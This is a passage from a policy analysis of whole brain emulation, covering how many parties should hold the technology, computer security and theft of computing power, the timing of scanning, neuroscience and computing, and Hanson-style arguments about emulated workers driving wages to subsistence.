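The first assumption to fail is that holders fail independently. Holders who run the same software share its flaws, and an intruder who finds one may get into every system at once. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, described the tradeoff as an open question in security research, since a single well-funded design can be very difficult to break into, but a successful break-in compromises everyone who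 uses it. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 holders fail together or not at all, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is back to 0.1 percent. The expected number of failures is still one a year, but they come as a thousand simultaneous failures about once in a thousand years, which other holders could hardly contain.

Uncertainty about p also matters. Suppose p is the same for every holder but equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 0.19 percent, so that the average is still 0.1 percent. The chance of a catastrophe among 1,000 holders within a year then falls from 63 percent to about 47 percent, because there is an even chance that all the holders are quite safe.

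Holders would also differ in what they could do. If 1,000 parties had the files but only 20 had enough computers to run them, the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse would be about 2 percent. The holders' character matters at least as much as their number. Ten reckless holders, each with a 5 percent chance of catastrophic misuse, would together create a 40 percent chance, while a thousand careful ones at 0.01 percent each would create less than a 10 percent chance. Someone could try to exclude reckless holders under controlled access, but not after an open release. The average holder is also likely to be worse as the number grows.

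The formula also leaves out anyone who might stop an attack. If defenders, including the other holders, prevented 99 percent of attempts, 1,000 holders would carry the same yearly risk as ten holders with no one to stop them. Wider access could itself strengthen the defence, but it would reduce the total risk only if each doubling of the number of holders cut the share of attempts that succeed by more than half. That might happen when a second or third capable holder appears and can watch the first, but it is much less plausible by the time the thousandth appears.

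A monopoly also carries risk. By this arithmetic, a sole holder with a 1 percent yearly chance of becoming a tyrant is as dangerous as ten independent holders with a 0.1 percent chance each. The calculation is a reason to keep the number of holders small and to choose them carefully, but it does not support reducing the number to one.

### When secure computers make openness safer

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the risk of brain emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe to them if owners can in practice enforce their property rights in CPU cycles (the basic units of a processor's work), but they think it is more likely to destabilize geopolitics if cycles are ultimately easy to steal. To them, opening the technology also appears to make it safer if operators can secure the computers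 that run emulations, but openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

Publishing emulation software gives an attacker little when ownership of computing power is secure. He gets the program but still has to buy or rent machines to run it on, which takes money and leaves records, and established powers can usually outspend him. Publication also adds checks on whoever leads in the technology, because independent researchers can look for flaws in the program and capable rivals can start without repeating the research.

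When computing power is easy to steal, an intruder with emulation software can run emulated workers on other people's machines. If he emulates skilled hackers, they can capture more machines, which run more hackers. Suppose each copy captures enough hardware each month to run another half a copy, while defenders recover a fifth of what the group holds. A hundred copies then grow by 30 percent a month and number about 2,300 after a year. If each copy instead captures enough for only a fifth of a copy and defenders recover half, the hundred shrink by 30 percent a month, and only one or two remain after a year. These rates are invented, but they show how a moderate shift in the balance between attackers and defenders could decide whether an outbreak spreads or dies out. Publishing the software would help both sides, so the effect of openness depends on which side it helps more.

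Theft on this scale would also unsettle relations between states. A government can estimate a rival's strength from the rival's data centres only if the rival can't take over anyone else's. If computers were insecure, an enemy could seize half of a country's emulated workforce overnight and put it to work, so each side would have a reason to strike early.

Poor security is also a problem for centralized control. If outsiders can break into the sole holder's systems, restricting authorization won't stop others from getting the technology, and those who do will be disproportionately skilled and unscrupulous. Secrecy would still keep out people who couldn't steal the technology, and it might delay the spread. But an insecure monopoly could bring most of the dangers of diffusion while leaving few honest rivals to help contain them. Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to some arguments that security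 is achievable, and tentatively recommended working towards emulation with open scientific methods and open-source software.

### Timing and the order of discoveries

According to Eckersley and Sandberg, the danger probably depends on the order of the research leading to emulation. Broadly, they think earlier emulation is safer, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. Early emulations would be few and expensive, and other people would have time to respond before there were many.

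In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 scenarios in which computing, scanning and neuroscience became good enough at different dates. Computing came last in 56 percent of them, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When computing came last, a million dollars could initially buy between a thousandth of an emulation and one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had kept improving in the meantime, so a million dollars could buy many emulations from the first day. In the most extreme quarter of those cases, the number reached several billion, though Sandberg was unsure how much weight such scenarios deserve.

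The amount of warning also depends on which technology arrives last. If computing is the bottleneck, researchers will emulate smaller animals first, and everyone can see that humans are next. A breakthrough in neuroscience might come suddenly, after a long period of no apparent progress. Sandberg advised readers to be very cautious about the predictions, since the model mostly combines his own guesses. With another set of data on computing, neuroscience arrived last in 51 percent of the scenarios and computing in only 32 percent.

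The model also suggests that the order in which the technologies mature matters more than an early date. Scenarios in which scanning or neuroscience came last tended to occur earlier than those in which computing came last, yet they were the ones that could start with many cheap emulations at once. For a gradual start, scanning and neuroscience have to be ready before computers are fast enough. If the price of computing halves every two years, an emulation that would cost $40,000 an hour to run today would cost about $39 an hour in twenty years. If the software arrived only then, the first emulation would already be cheaper than many of the people it could replace.

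Developing brain emulation quickly would also leave engineers less time to make computers secure, and it would give AI developers partial results sooner. The AI boom has weakened the case for haste since 2014, because data centres built for other purposes could now run the first emulations, using millions of chips even if each may still be slow for the task.

Eckersley and Sandberg also predict, in what they call a weaker and more scenario-dependent claim, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If scans accumulated for years before anyone could run them, many different people could be emulated as soon as the software was finished. If scanning came last, the first team might have only one suitable brain and copy it many times. In his own model, Sandberg similarly expects that a few brains may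 serve as templates for many emulations when scanning is the bottleneck. A more varied first population would make it harder for a single lineage to fill every post in a government.

A collection of scans could also be stolen before anyone is able to run them. A thief could take them while security is weak and wait for the software, so a leak that seemed harmless at the time would become serious a decade later. A large collection seems unlikely soon, though, because a first scan would cost at least several billion dollars.

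The two recommendations can also conflict. If scanning comes early and neuroscience comes last, the first population of emulations may be varied, but it could also arrive suddenly and on cheap hardware. The recommendations are compatible only if scanning comes first, neuroscience second and sufficient computing power last. No research funder controls that whole sequence, but one could speed up neuroscience, which would make computing power more likely to come last.

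### How secure computers are now

Research on AI and cyber conflict does not settle which of Eckersley and Sandberg's two worlds we live in. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how better AI would affect each. He concluded that there is no single answer, because AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He found that scholars lean towards thinking attackers have historically had the advantage, but there is no consensus. Even estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of about a million.

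AI systems have become considerably more capable since Lohn wrote in April 2025, but a more capable system can help companies repair flaws as well as intruders exploit them. Who benefits depends partly on who gets the system first and how quickly defenders fix the flaws it finds.

The advantages Lohn lists for attackers and defenders apply differently to the theft of computing power and the theft of scans. The defensive advantages he considers include defenders' ability to observe their own networks and the time that attacks take. Both make it harder to steal computing power, because the thief has to stay hidden for as long as the emulation runs, on machines whose owner expects to use them. The offensive advantages include needing to succeed only once. This helps someone stealing a scan, who can leave after copying it, with the original still in place.

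The large size of brain scans gives them some protection against theft. A file of 3 to 5 petabytes would take three to five days to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, and nine to fifteen months at one gigabit, so an alert operator has a good chance of noticing the transfer. An insider carrying the file out of the building would need 100 to 170 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Insiders are still a serious threat, as Lohn points out, because their access lets them do great damage with little technical skill. Emulation software would probably be far smaller than a scan and much easier to steal.

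Hardware and scans are also likely to have different owners. Large organizations can afford round-the-clock security teams, while smaller ones can't afford large teams or the most talented defenders. Anyone who can run an emulation at today's prices owns or rents a very large data centre, and these are the most likely to have good security. Hospitals, small laboratories or the families of the dead might hold scans, so many scans could be insecure even when the hardware is fairly secure.

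Eckersley himself said in the 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy that truly secure systems would require engineers to rebuild hardware from the ground up. Most devices leak information through their timing, power use or radio emissions, and many contain small embedded computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has rigorously re-engineered. His position is compatible with the paper's tentative optimism, because a flaw that engineers could remove by rebuilding is deep but avoidable. But it means that the condition for safe openness was not met in 2015, and the companies developing AI had stronger incentives to be first than to rebuild hardware.

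Human emulation is probably decades away, so today's computer security is only weak evidence of how secure systems will be then. The evidence so far supports more openness about software than about scans. Owners of large data centres seem better able to keep control of their processors than scattered custodians are to keep every scan from leaking.

### Whether electricity use would expose a hidden emulation

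Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, takes a much more relaxed view. In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, written for the organization, Wong (2024) argued that an emulation bent on destruction would stand out because it would use extraordinary amounts of power and make suspicious hardware purchases. He allowed an exception for the world's few very large data centres, which he said are constantly monitored.

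Wong has a point about power at today's efficiency. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw 14 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average demand of 12,000 American homes. That would be impossible to hide in a basement but easy to hide in a data centre that draws 500 megawatts, where it would be less than 3 percent of the load. Since a human emulation would need a very large data centre anyway, Wong's exception covers nearly every case that could arise soon. His argument then depends on the monitoring, but a power meter only measures how much electricity a customer uses, and an emulation might look much like the training of an AI model. An order for 20,000 chips is no longer unusual enough to prove anything either.

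Stolen computing would weaken both of Wong's signals, because the thief buys no hardware and the electricity appears on the victim's bill. If the thief takes over machines that were already busy, total electricity use may hardly change. The owner would eventually notice the missing capacity, but that detection would depend on the owner's competence rather than on Wong's signals.

Spreading an emulation over many small computers would be harder. Criminals already hijack other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, but that job divides into separate pieces, while an emulation's neurons have to signal to one another constantly. If the machines had to exchange signals once for every millisecond of brain time, and each exchange over the internet took 50 milliseconds, the emulation would run at one-fiftieth of normal speed. Eight hours of its work would take nearly 17 days. This would be useless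 for defending a network under attack, but might be acceptable to someone who could wait for a chemist's work or the answer to one question. Running more slowly also reduces the power use that could reveal the emulation. As Sandberg notes, a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, though the full state of the brain still has to be stored.

This signal would weaken as computers became more efficient. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulation uses much more energy than a biological brain, and in some it would need more than the world's electricity production at the time he wrote. But in scenarios where neuroscience comes late, computers are by then so efficient that an emulation needs very little power. If efficiency doubled every two years, 14 megawatts would fall to 14 kilowatts in twenty years, which would attract no attention in an ordinary office building.

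Wong also doubts that copying would make a bad person much more dangerous. He argues that a hundred clones of someone who can't do nuclear physics still can't do it, and that even if one learned, the rest probably wouldn't. But whoever held the emulations would then copy the one that had learned. Wong adds that people lose interest in revenge and would rather go to the beach than spend centuries plotting. An ordinary person might give up, but a captor could save an emulation while it was angry and restart that copy whenever its anger faded. Wong's stronger point is that running millions of clones would be extremely expensive. As long as that remains true, electricity bills and chip shortages will do more to prevent misuse than any limit on human motivation.

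## Copying, competition and the fall of wages to subsistence

Wide access could also do harm without theft or sabotage. If emulations became cheap to run, people who lawfully paid for copies of willing workers could together push wages down to subsistence, which for an emulation is just enough to cover hardware, energy and other running costs. The argument goes back to Hanson's 1994 essay.

### One more contract lawyer

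Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start without them. She might agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living on what it could earn. The copy could even start out in debt for its own hardware if wages were high enough to repay the loan.

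Suppose clients pay contract lawyers $100 an hour, a copy costs $10 an hour to run, and the lawyer thinks a copy's life would be worth living on $12 an hour. Each new copy then creates a gain of $88 an hour, which it can divide with whoever financed it. If there are 10,000 lawyers, and each 1 percent rise in their number lowers pay by a third of a percent, one more copy lowers every lawyer's pay by a third of a cent an hour. Together they lose $33 an hour, which their clients save. But the lawyer deciding whether to copy herself loses only a third of a cent of her own pay, so she still has reason to make more copies.

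Pay stops falling at $12, when there are about 5.8 million contract lawyers. Nearly all of them are copies of one woman, and anyone who wanted more than $12 has left the trade. If another lawyer would accept $11, that lawyer's copies would replace the first woman's. The average lawyer's attitude therefore hardly matters. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing people in each trade, enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high.

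Hanson thought wages might stop falling when no capable emulation considers another copy worth making at the going wage ($12 in the example), or only when emulations couldn't live on less ($10). He admitted that few productive people today would work for subsistence wages, but he expected selection among copies to push wages towards the lower figure.

### What the wage has to cover

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a more exact rule. When people can make emulation hardware quickly and in quantity, the wage for each kind of job falls to the sum of three things:

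wage = hardware cost + training cost ÷ number of trained copies + premium needed to attract a competitor

Training costs matter much less for emulations than for human workers. Suppose training one emulation as a surgeon costs $2 million, and 1,000 copies of her then work 2,000 hours each. Training adds $2,000 per copy, or $1 an hour. With ten copies it would add $100 an hour, and with a million copies a tenth of a cent. A long education protects human surgeons from competition because each competitor has to go through it, but a lineage of emulated surgeons has to pay for it only once.

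The premium exists because training is a sunk cost. If two lineages had each trained a surgeon and then competed on price, each would gain by undercutting the other until the wage covered only the hardware, and neither would recover its $2 million. A lineage that foresaw this wouldn't train a surgeon unless it expected a wage above the hardware cost. Long contracts could solve the problem. A reply on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, evidently written by Hanson, says that contracts have to cover fixed costs such as training and marketing, because lineages without such contracts go bankrupt.

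The hardware cost of an hour's work depends on how much the emulation rests. If hardware costs $2 an hour, a copy that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs $6 for every hour worked, while one that ends after its eight hours of work needs only $2. Hanson told io9 that this saving is so large that most emulated workers would be short-lived copies. Instead of ending, a copy could retire and run at a thousandth of normal speed, which would cost a fifth of a cent an hour. Where copies are willing to end after a shift, the subsistence wage only has to cover the hardware for the hours worked, and workers who want time off have to compete with those copies.

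### Low wages in a rich economy

An economy can become much richer while wages fall. Economists often describe production with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies powers of labour (L) and capital (K) by a level of technology (A). With a capital share of one third it is

Y = A × L^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where Y is total output. In a competitive market each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is two thirds of Y divided by L. Suppose emulations raise the number of workers a thousandfold while technology and all other capital, such as factories and roads, stay the same. Output rises by a factor of 1,000^(2/3), which is 100. A hundred times the output, shared among a thousand times the workers, leaves each with a tenth of the old wage.

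For a country with 10 million workers who each earn $50,000 a year, the results are as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, including emulations | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Wage per worker | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Total output | $750 billion | $75 trillion |
| Total wages | $500 billion | $50 trillion |
| Income of other capital | $250 billion | $25 trillion |

At 2,000 hours a year, the hourly wage falls from $25 to $2.50. If $2.50 just covers an emulation's running costs, nearly all of the $50 trillion pays for chips and power, and much of it goes to whoever owns them. Even without that money, the owners of other capital receive 33 times what the whole country used to produce.

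How a human worker in this country fares depends on how much capital she owns. A worker with no capital loses 90 percent of her income. A worker who also had an average share of the capital, worth $25,000 a year, now receives $2.5 million a year from it, so her lost wages matter little. A worker breaks even if her capital brought in $455 a year before the change, because she gains $45,000 a year from it, as much as she loses in wages. At a 5 percent return, that requires about $9,000 in savings.

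The figure assumes that her savings earn the average return, that nobody confiscates them and that her living costs don't rise. Many people would fail the test anyway because they have no savings. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to rely less on their ability to earn wages by diversifying into assets such as mutual funds and real estate, and to consider selling fractions of their future wages. Bryan Caplan, paraphrasing a later statement by Hanson on Econlib, described a world in which machines earn only their subsistence while far fewer humans consume well above it. Both men expected human wages to fall too, leaving humans to live off their property.

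### If other capital grows too

The worked example keeps other capital fixed, which exaggerates the fall in wages for a given number of workers. If factories and roads also multiplied a thousandfold, wages would not fall at all. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025, considers this case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. The analysis applies equally to cheap emulations. In the short run, computers may multiply faster than railways and factories, so other capital becomes scarce and wages fall. In the long run, land and energy are scarce, and investment can't multiply them.

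The fixed supply of land lowers wages slowly in this kind of model. Suppose labour receives 60 percent of output, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, wages fall only by half. For wages to fall to a tenth, both would have to grow ten-billion-fold. Better technology could easily outweigh a halving, so Epoch AI finds it plausible that wages will rise for many years after AGI arrives. But innovation has limits. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Epoch AI guesses that there is roughly a one in three chance that human wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

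Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reaches a harsher result even though capital grows in his model. Investors there can buy either ordinary computers or machines that replace workers. If a machine worker earned more than its hardware could earn elsewhere, investors would build more machine workers until the difference disappeared. Its wage therefore equals the rent on its hardware:

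wage = hardware price × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price falls)

If the hardware for an emulated worker costs $10,000, the interest rate is 10 percent and hardware prices halve every two years (a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year), the wage is about $4,500 a year. Two years later it is half that. More factories can't raise the wage for long, because investors respond to any rise by building more workers.

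Total income meanwhile grows very quickly. With numbers Hanson considered conservative, the model economy grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines can replace workers and 45 percent a year afterwards. Output then doubles about every 18 months, but the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so output per machine worker keeps falling. Human income can still rise rapidly if humans keep a constant share of the capital. Human wages can also rise if people insist that real humans provide certain services, perhaps for status. If such jobs kept a 5 percent share of output, the economy would double every 27 months instead.

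The model assumes that builders can produce machines instantly, which makes the transition look faster than it would be. Hanson also cited his own projection from historical growth that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He stressed that this projection was very uncertain, and the faster growth has not happened. The direction of wages in the model depends only on machines being able to do nearly every job and continuing to get cheaper, not on that date.

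Neither analysis implies that human wages would stay above some minimum. In the past, when wages fell below subsistence, people starved and the number of workers eventually fell. Emulations don't eat, and they could subsist on far less than humans. Some economists reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work at which they are least inferior. That may give them jobs, but the jobs may not pay enough to live on. If an emulation that costs $1 an hour can do in one hour what takes a person two, no employer will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. Epoch AI adds that computer owners might outbid farmers for land, making food more expensive as wages fall.

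### Willing workers, cheap chips and time to build

Workers' willingness to be copied for very low pay is probably the easiest condition to meet. If one lawyer in 100,000 would accept, a country with a million lawyers has ten who would, and copies of any one of them could supply the whole market. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that some would agree because they wouldn't regard a copy's troubles as their own. Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. He was objecting to Hanson's habit of predicting emulations' behaviour from that of ordinary humans, but copying such people would also make the fall in wages more likely.

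The first scans would offer fewer people to choose from, since a lawyer willing to be copied would also have to be willing to give up her body. Hanson thought many early emulations might come from cryonics patients, people who had arranged to have their bodies or heads frozen at death, and their professional knowledge might be decades old. A copy could also wake up in debt and change its mind about repaying. Hanson suggested that lenders could discourage this by refusing loans to every copy in a lineage if one had defaulted on purpose.

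Hardware is a much bigger obstacle. At $40,000 an hour, an emulation costs 1,600 times the $25 wage in the worked example. If that price halved every two years, it would take about 21 years to reach $25 and 28 years to reach $2.50. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson suggested that unregulated wages might be $1 a year. At the same rate of improvement, the price would take about 57 years to fall to that level. Nobody knows whether computing will keep getting cheaper for so long.

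Builders would also need time to produce enough machines. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so a thousandfold increase would mean 3.5 trillion emulations. All the AI chips that exist at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000. Reaching 3.5 trillion from there would take 31 doublings, which is 31 years if capacity doubles yearly and about two and a half years if it doubles monthly. Wages for desk work could fall sooner than wages for physical work, since early emulations would lack good bodies. Hanson expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers' jobs.

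Emulations could be earning subsistence wages long before human wages fell. Suppose an emulation can earn $200 an hour and costs $50 an hour to run, but chips are scarce while copies willing to work are plentiful. Chip owners can then raise the rent until a copy keeps barely enough to make the work worthwhile, perhaps paying out $198 of the $200 it earns. There would be too few emulations to noticeably affect the pay of human professionals, and chip owners would collect the gain.

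Governments could also prevent the fall in wages by capping copies or setting a minimum wage, if such rules could be enforced. Hanson, however, expects employers to evade them by using hidden copies of themselves.

### Cheaper minds that are not human

All of this assumes that someone still wants to hire a human-like mind. According to the 2026 memo that gives the $40,000 estimate, hardly anyone would, because ordinary AI would probably arrive first and do the same work for far less money. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. The gap is even wider for a single task. An AI model uses about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge) to write a 2,000-word document, which costs 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, more than a million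 times as much.

These comparisons ignore quality, and the memo acknowledges that they are not all like for like. But the emulation would have to be at least a thousand times better to justify its cost. The memo also argues that this disadvantage will probably last, because the brain evolved under tight physical constraints and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, and an accurate copy would reproduce these inefficiencies.

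Hanson, by contrast, argues in Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that emulations could win back many of the jobs that humans had lost to computers. He thinks the main advantage of artificial software over brains is that it runs on hardware that keeps improving, and emulations would share that hardware. Old technologies also often survive next to new ones when the work is varied. People still walk, build with wood and buy paper books, and mental work is extremely varied. Hanson considers his scenario relevant even if emulations earn only 10 percent of world income, and he raised his estimate of the chance that it will be a useful guide from at least 5 percent to 80 percent.

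Hanson's reasoning depends on AI software improving gradually, one tool at a time. He calls it "pretty crazy" to think that a team could find a few insights that produce a system able to do nearly all mental work. In the io9 interview he said that veteran AI researchers typically reported progress of five to ten percent of the way to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, software able to do most human work would be two to four centuries away. AI has since advanced far faster. General-purpose models came to handle a wide range of mental tasks without any single team inventing everything at once, so Hanson could be right that innovation is gradual but wrong about how much work it leaves for emulations.

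Two programs that run on the same kind of chip can still differ in cost, because one may need more chips to do the same work. If engineers could compress an emulation enough to match Carlsmith's much lower estimate of the computation required, it would fit on about 20 chips and cost $40 an hour, and could compete with AI models that use 8 to 16. According to the memo, such compression might work for a few seconds of behaviour but probably wouldn't preserve how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. Hanson's economy of emulations depends on whether compression can preserve that development.

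If ordinary AI is cheaper than emulation, falling wages are a much weaker reason to restrict emulation. Human wages might fall just as far anyway, and nobody could protect them by restricting access to scans or software. Emulations would find work mainly where a customer wanted a particular person, such as a trusted adviser or a dead founder. Such an adviser's lineage of copies would have no close competitors and might earn well above subsistence.

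### Who counts as poor

Readers have often mistaken Hanson's forecast of low wages for a recommendation. Hughes wrote in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that Hanson had described a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied that he had mainly tried to predict what would happen with little regulation, which is where economists usually begin. Hughes then argued that most people would not trust a promise of greater total wealth from elites they couldn't control. He wanted a basic income, limits on working hours and a slower transition. He suggested a law reserving at least 30 percent of every emulation's processing time for its own enrichment.

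Hanson agreed that the scenario was frightening but asked whom Hughes wanted to tax and whom he wanted to help. "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", Hughes answered. Hanson thought this did not settle who counts as rich or poor. A lineage of a million copies might have $1,000 each, while a human has $100,000. The human is a hundred times richer than any one copy, but the lineage as a whole is ten thousand times richer than the human. If a year of life costs a copy $500 and a human $20,000, the copy can live on its savings for two years and the human for five. Hanson also asked whether a human who could become a cheaper emulation but refused should have a weaker claim to help, and Hughes agreed to some extent.

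Hanson noted in 1994 that a tax on emulations to support unemployed humans would, counted per copy, take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He still preferred it to a ban. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, go further and argue that mass-produced digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than any human, partly because together they could benefit so much. If $5,000 buys a year of life for one emulation and a modest holiday for a rich human, a policy that gave their interests equal weight would move money away from humans. Many people who share Hughes's concern for equality would probably reject that result.

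Hughes's argument about power was stronger. The Cobb-Douglas example doesn't ensure that ordinary people own capital, and those who don't would need help from those who do. Hanson replied, correctly, that his scenario was compatible with both concentrated and widespread ownership, but that gives a person without savings no reason to expect widespread ownership. Hughes admitted that he didn't know how a democracy should count copies. He wondered about a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

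### Whether subsistence lives are bad

A subsistence wage limits what an emulation can spend, but its life could still be pleasant or miserable. In virtual reality, emulations need never feel hunger, disease or physical pain, and Hanson told io9 that spectacular surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain. An emulation at subsistence would mainly lack free time, because it has to pay for hardware for every hour it exists.

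How much an emulation lacks depends on how close to subsistence wages settle. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* asked whether Hanson meant wages 1 percent above subsistence or 50 percent. A reply, evidently from Hanson, offered 10 percent as a guess at the typical margin. Beyond any rest it needs to stay productive, an emulation could turn a 10 percent margin into one free hour for every ten it works, and a 50 percent margin into five. At 10 percent, it has to save for ten weeks to survive one week without a job, so it can hardly refuse a bad employer. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion argued that a low wage is not like slavery, since most people in history were poor without being slaves. But those people could usually stay alive for a while without an employer, whereas an emulation that can't pay its rent may stop running.

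*The Age of Em* also notes that almost all animals and most humans who ever lived have lived near subsistence. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's attempts at reassurance consistently backfire. Hanson's comparison shows that people can value a hard life, but not that anyone should create billions more such lives.

In the debate with Hughes, Hanson said that creating creatures with lives worth living should count as a moral good. He therefore counted it against policies that greatly raise the wages of a few emulations if they prevent vast numbers of others from existing, though he added that this need not be decisive. Hughes held that only existing people have rights and that nobody is obliged to create happy ones. He asked whether Hanson accepted the "repugnant conclusion", the idea that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and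 much happier one because its total happiness is greater. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him.

Suppose 10 million people each have a welfare of 100, on a scale where zero is a life neither good nor bad. Their total welfare is 1 billion. Ten billion emulations with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 10 billion, which is a better outcome by total welfare but a much worse one by average welfare. If each emulation's welfare is really −1, the total is −10 billion, and the outcome is worse by both measures. Because so many lives are so close to zero, a small mistake about their welfare reverses the answer for anyone who judges by the total.

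It would be easy to misjudge whether emulations' lives are worth living. Hanson's evidence that they are is largely that emulations would choose them, but employers and lenders would have selected emulations for making that choice. A mind could want to continue, and work hard to do so, while feeling bad most of the time. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom considers it unclear whether emulations would be happy working constantly. Selection might favour people who love their work, and common sources of unhappiness, such as injury, would be gone. He worries that in the longer run the most competitive minds might have no conscious experience, in which case their total welfare would be zero however many there were.

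Hanson asks critics to study emulated lives in detail before condemning them, as parents should before disowning a child. That is sensible advice once emulations exist, but before then, uncertainty about their lives seems a better argument for starting with a few and asking them what their lives are like, while making sure they can safely complain.

### What a sole holder would do

Centralized control would not necessarily stop wages from falling to subsistence. A sole holder of the technology could keep wages high by refusing to make more copies, but would have little reason to.

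In the earlier example of a country with a $25 wage, a copy might cost $2.50 an hour to run. Each additional copy earns the sole holder the going wage but slightly lowers the wage of all the others. In this model those losses add up to a third of the wage, so the holder keeps adding copies until two thirds of the wage equals the running cost. The wage is then $3.75, one and a half times the running cost. Human workers would lose 85 percent of their wage, instead of the 90 percent they would lose under competition. The table compares this outcome with other possible wages and shows each kind of income per human worker, regardless of who receives it.

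| Hourly wage | Workers, compared with before | Output, compared with before | Yearly income of other capital, per human worker | Yearly profit from copies, per human worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | 1 | 1 | $25,000 | none |
| $12.50 | 8 | 4 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| $3.75 | 296 | 44 | $1.1 million | $740,000 |
| $2.50 | 1,000 | 100 | $2.5 million | none |

Clients would pay the holder the higher price of $3.75, but the holder could pay the emulations just enough to keep them running and cooperative. A monopoly would still cause most of the fall in human wages and leave the emulations at subsistence, while producing less than half as much as competition would. If the holder also owned the country's other capital, it would add copies until the wage fell to $2.50, because its factories would gain whatever its labour business lost.

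Removing the markup would not require wide diffusion. If two equal holders each decided how many copies to run, taking the other's number as given, the wage would be $3.00. With ten holders, it would be $2.59. The holders could agree to run fewer copies, and Hanson expected some lineages to centralize such decisions, but each holder would profit by secretly running more.

In this model, a sole holder that wanted to protect workers could set the wage at $12.50 and share its profits, which would give each citizen $265,000 a year. It would help citizens more by letting the wage fall to $2.50 and dividing the income from capital equally, which would give each about $2.5 million a year. The higher wage makes sense only if citizens doubt that the payments would continue. They might well doubt it, because the holder would lose nothing if they went on strike.

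## Whether open competition leaves a few lineages dominant

A market in emulations could have many owners and many copies but very few different people. Suppose 1,000 companies each run 10,000 emulations, drawn equally from the same dozen lineages. No company has more than 0.1 percent of the 10 million workers, so a competition authority would see no cause for concern. But in every company, one worker in twelve is a copy of the same person. A lie that deceived one of these copies would probably deceive most of the other 833,000. If one came to hate her employer, copies at all 1,000 companies might come to hate theirs in the same month.

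Independent owners check one another less if the minds working for them are all alike. Wide access could lead to a market of similar minds if the first people scanned keep their head start, or if competition later eliminates most lineages.

### The first few dozen people

In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected the first few people scanned to have a strong advantage if a scan cost far more than a copy, or if computers were so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast. They would have more experience and lower costs than latecomers, and employers would already know how well they worked. Billions of copies of the first few dozen might then fill almost every kind of job.

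At present prices, the cost of scanning would do little to protect established lineages from newcomers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a new scan would cost $4 billion. That is as much as running one copy for 11 years at about $350 million a year. If a newcomer spread the cost of the scan over 1,000 copies that each worked for ten years, it would add $400,000 a year per copy, or about 0.1 percent of the running cost. An established lineage that had already paid for its scan could therefore hardly undercut the newcomer.

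This would change if computing became cheaper and scanning did not. If running costs halved every two years for 20 years, a copy would cost about $340,000 a year to run, and the same $400,000 would more than double the newcomer's costs. A newcomer with a million copies would still pay only $400 a year per copy for the scan. An expensive scan would therefore be a bigger barrier to people who could serve only a small market than to people who could take over a large one.

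Experience could protect the early lineages better. A one-year head start gives an emulation five years of practice at five times human speed, the fastest the memo considers, and 260 years at 260 times, a speed Hanson used in one of his examples. But he noted that people learn most jobs by working alongside others. A fast emulation can master the textbooks quickly, but it has to wait for its colleagues while they are still human. He also thought emulations might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. Their lineage would then have to return to a younger saved state, which would limit the gap in experience.

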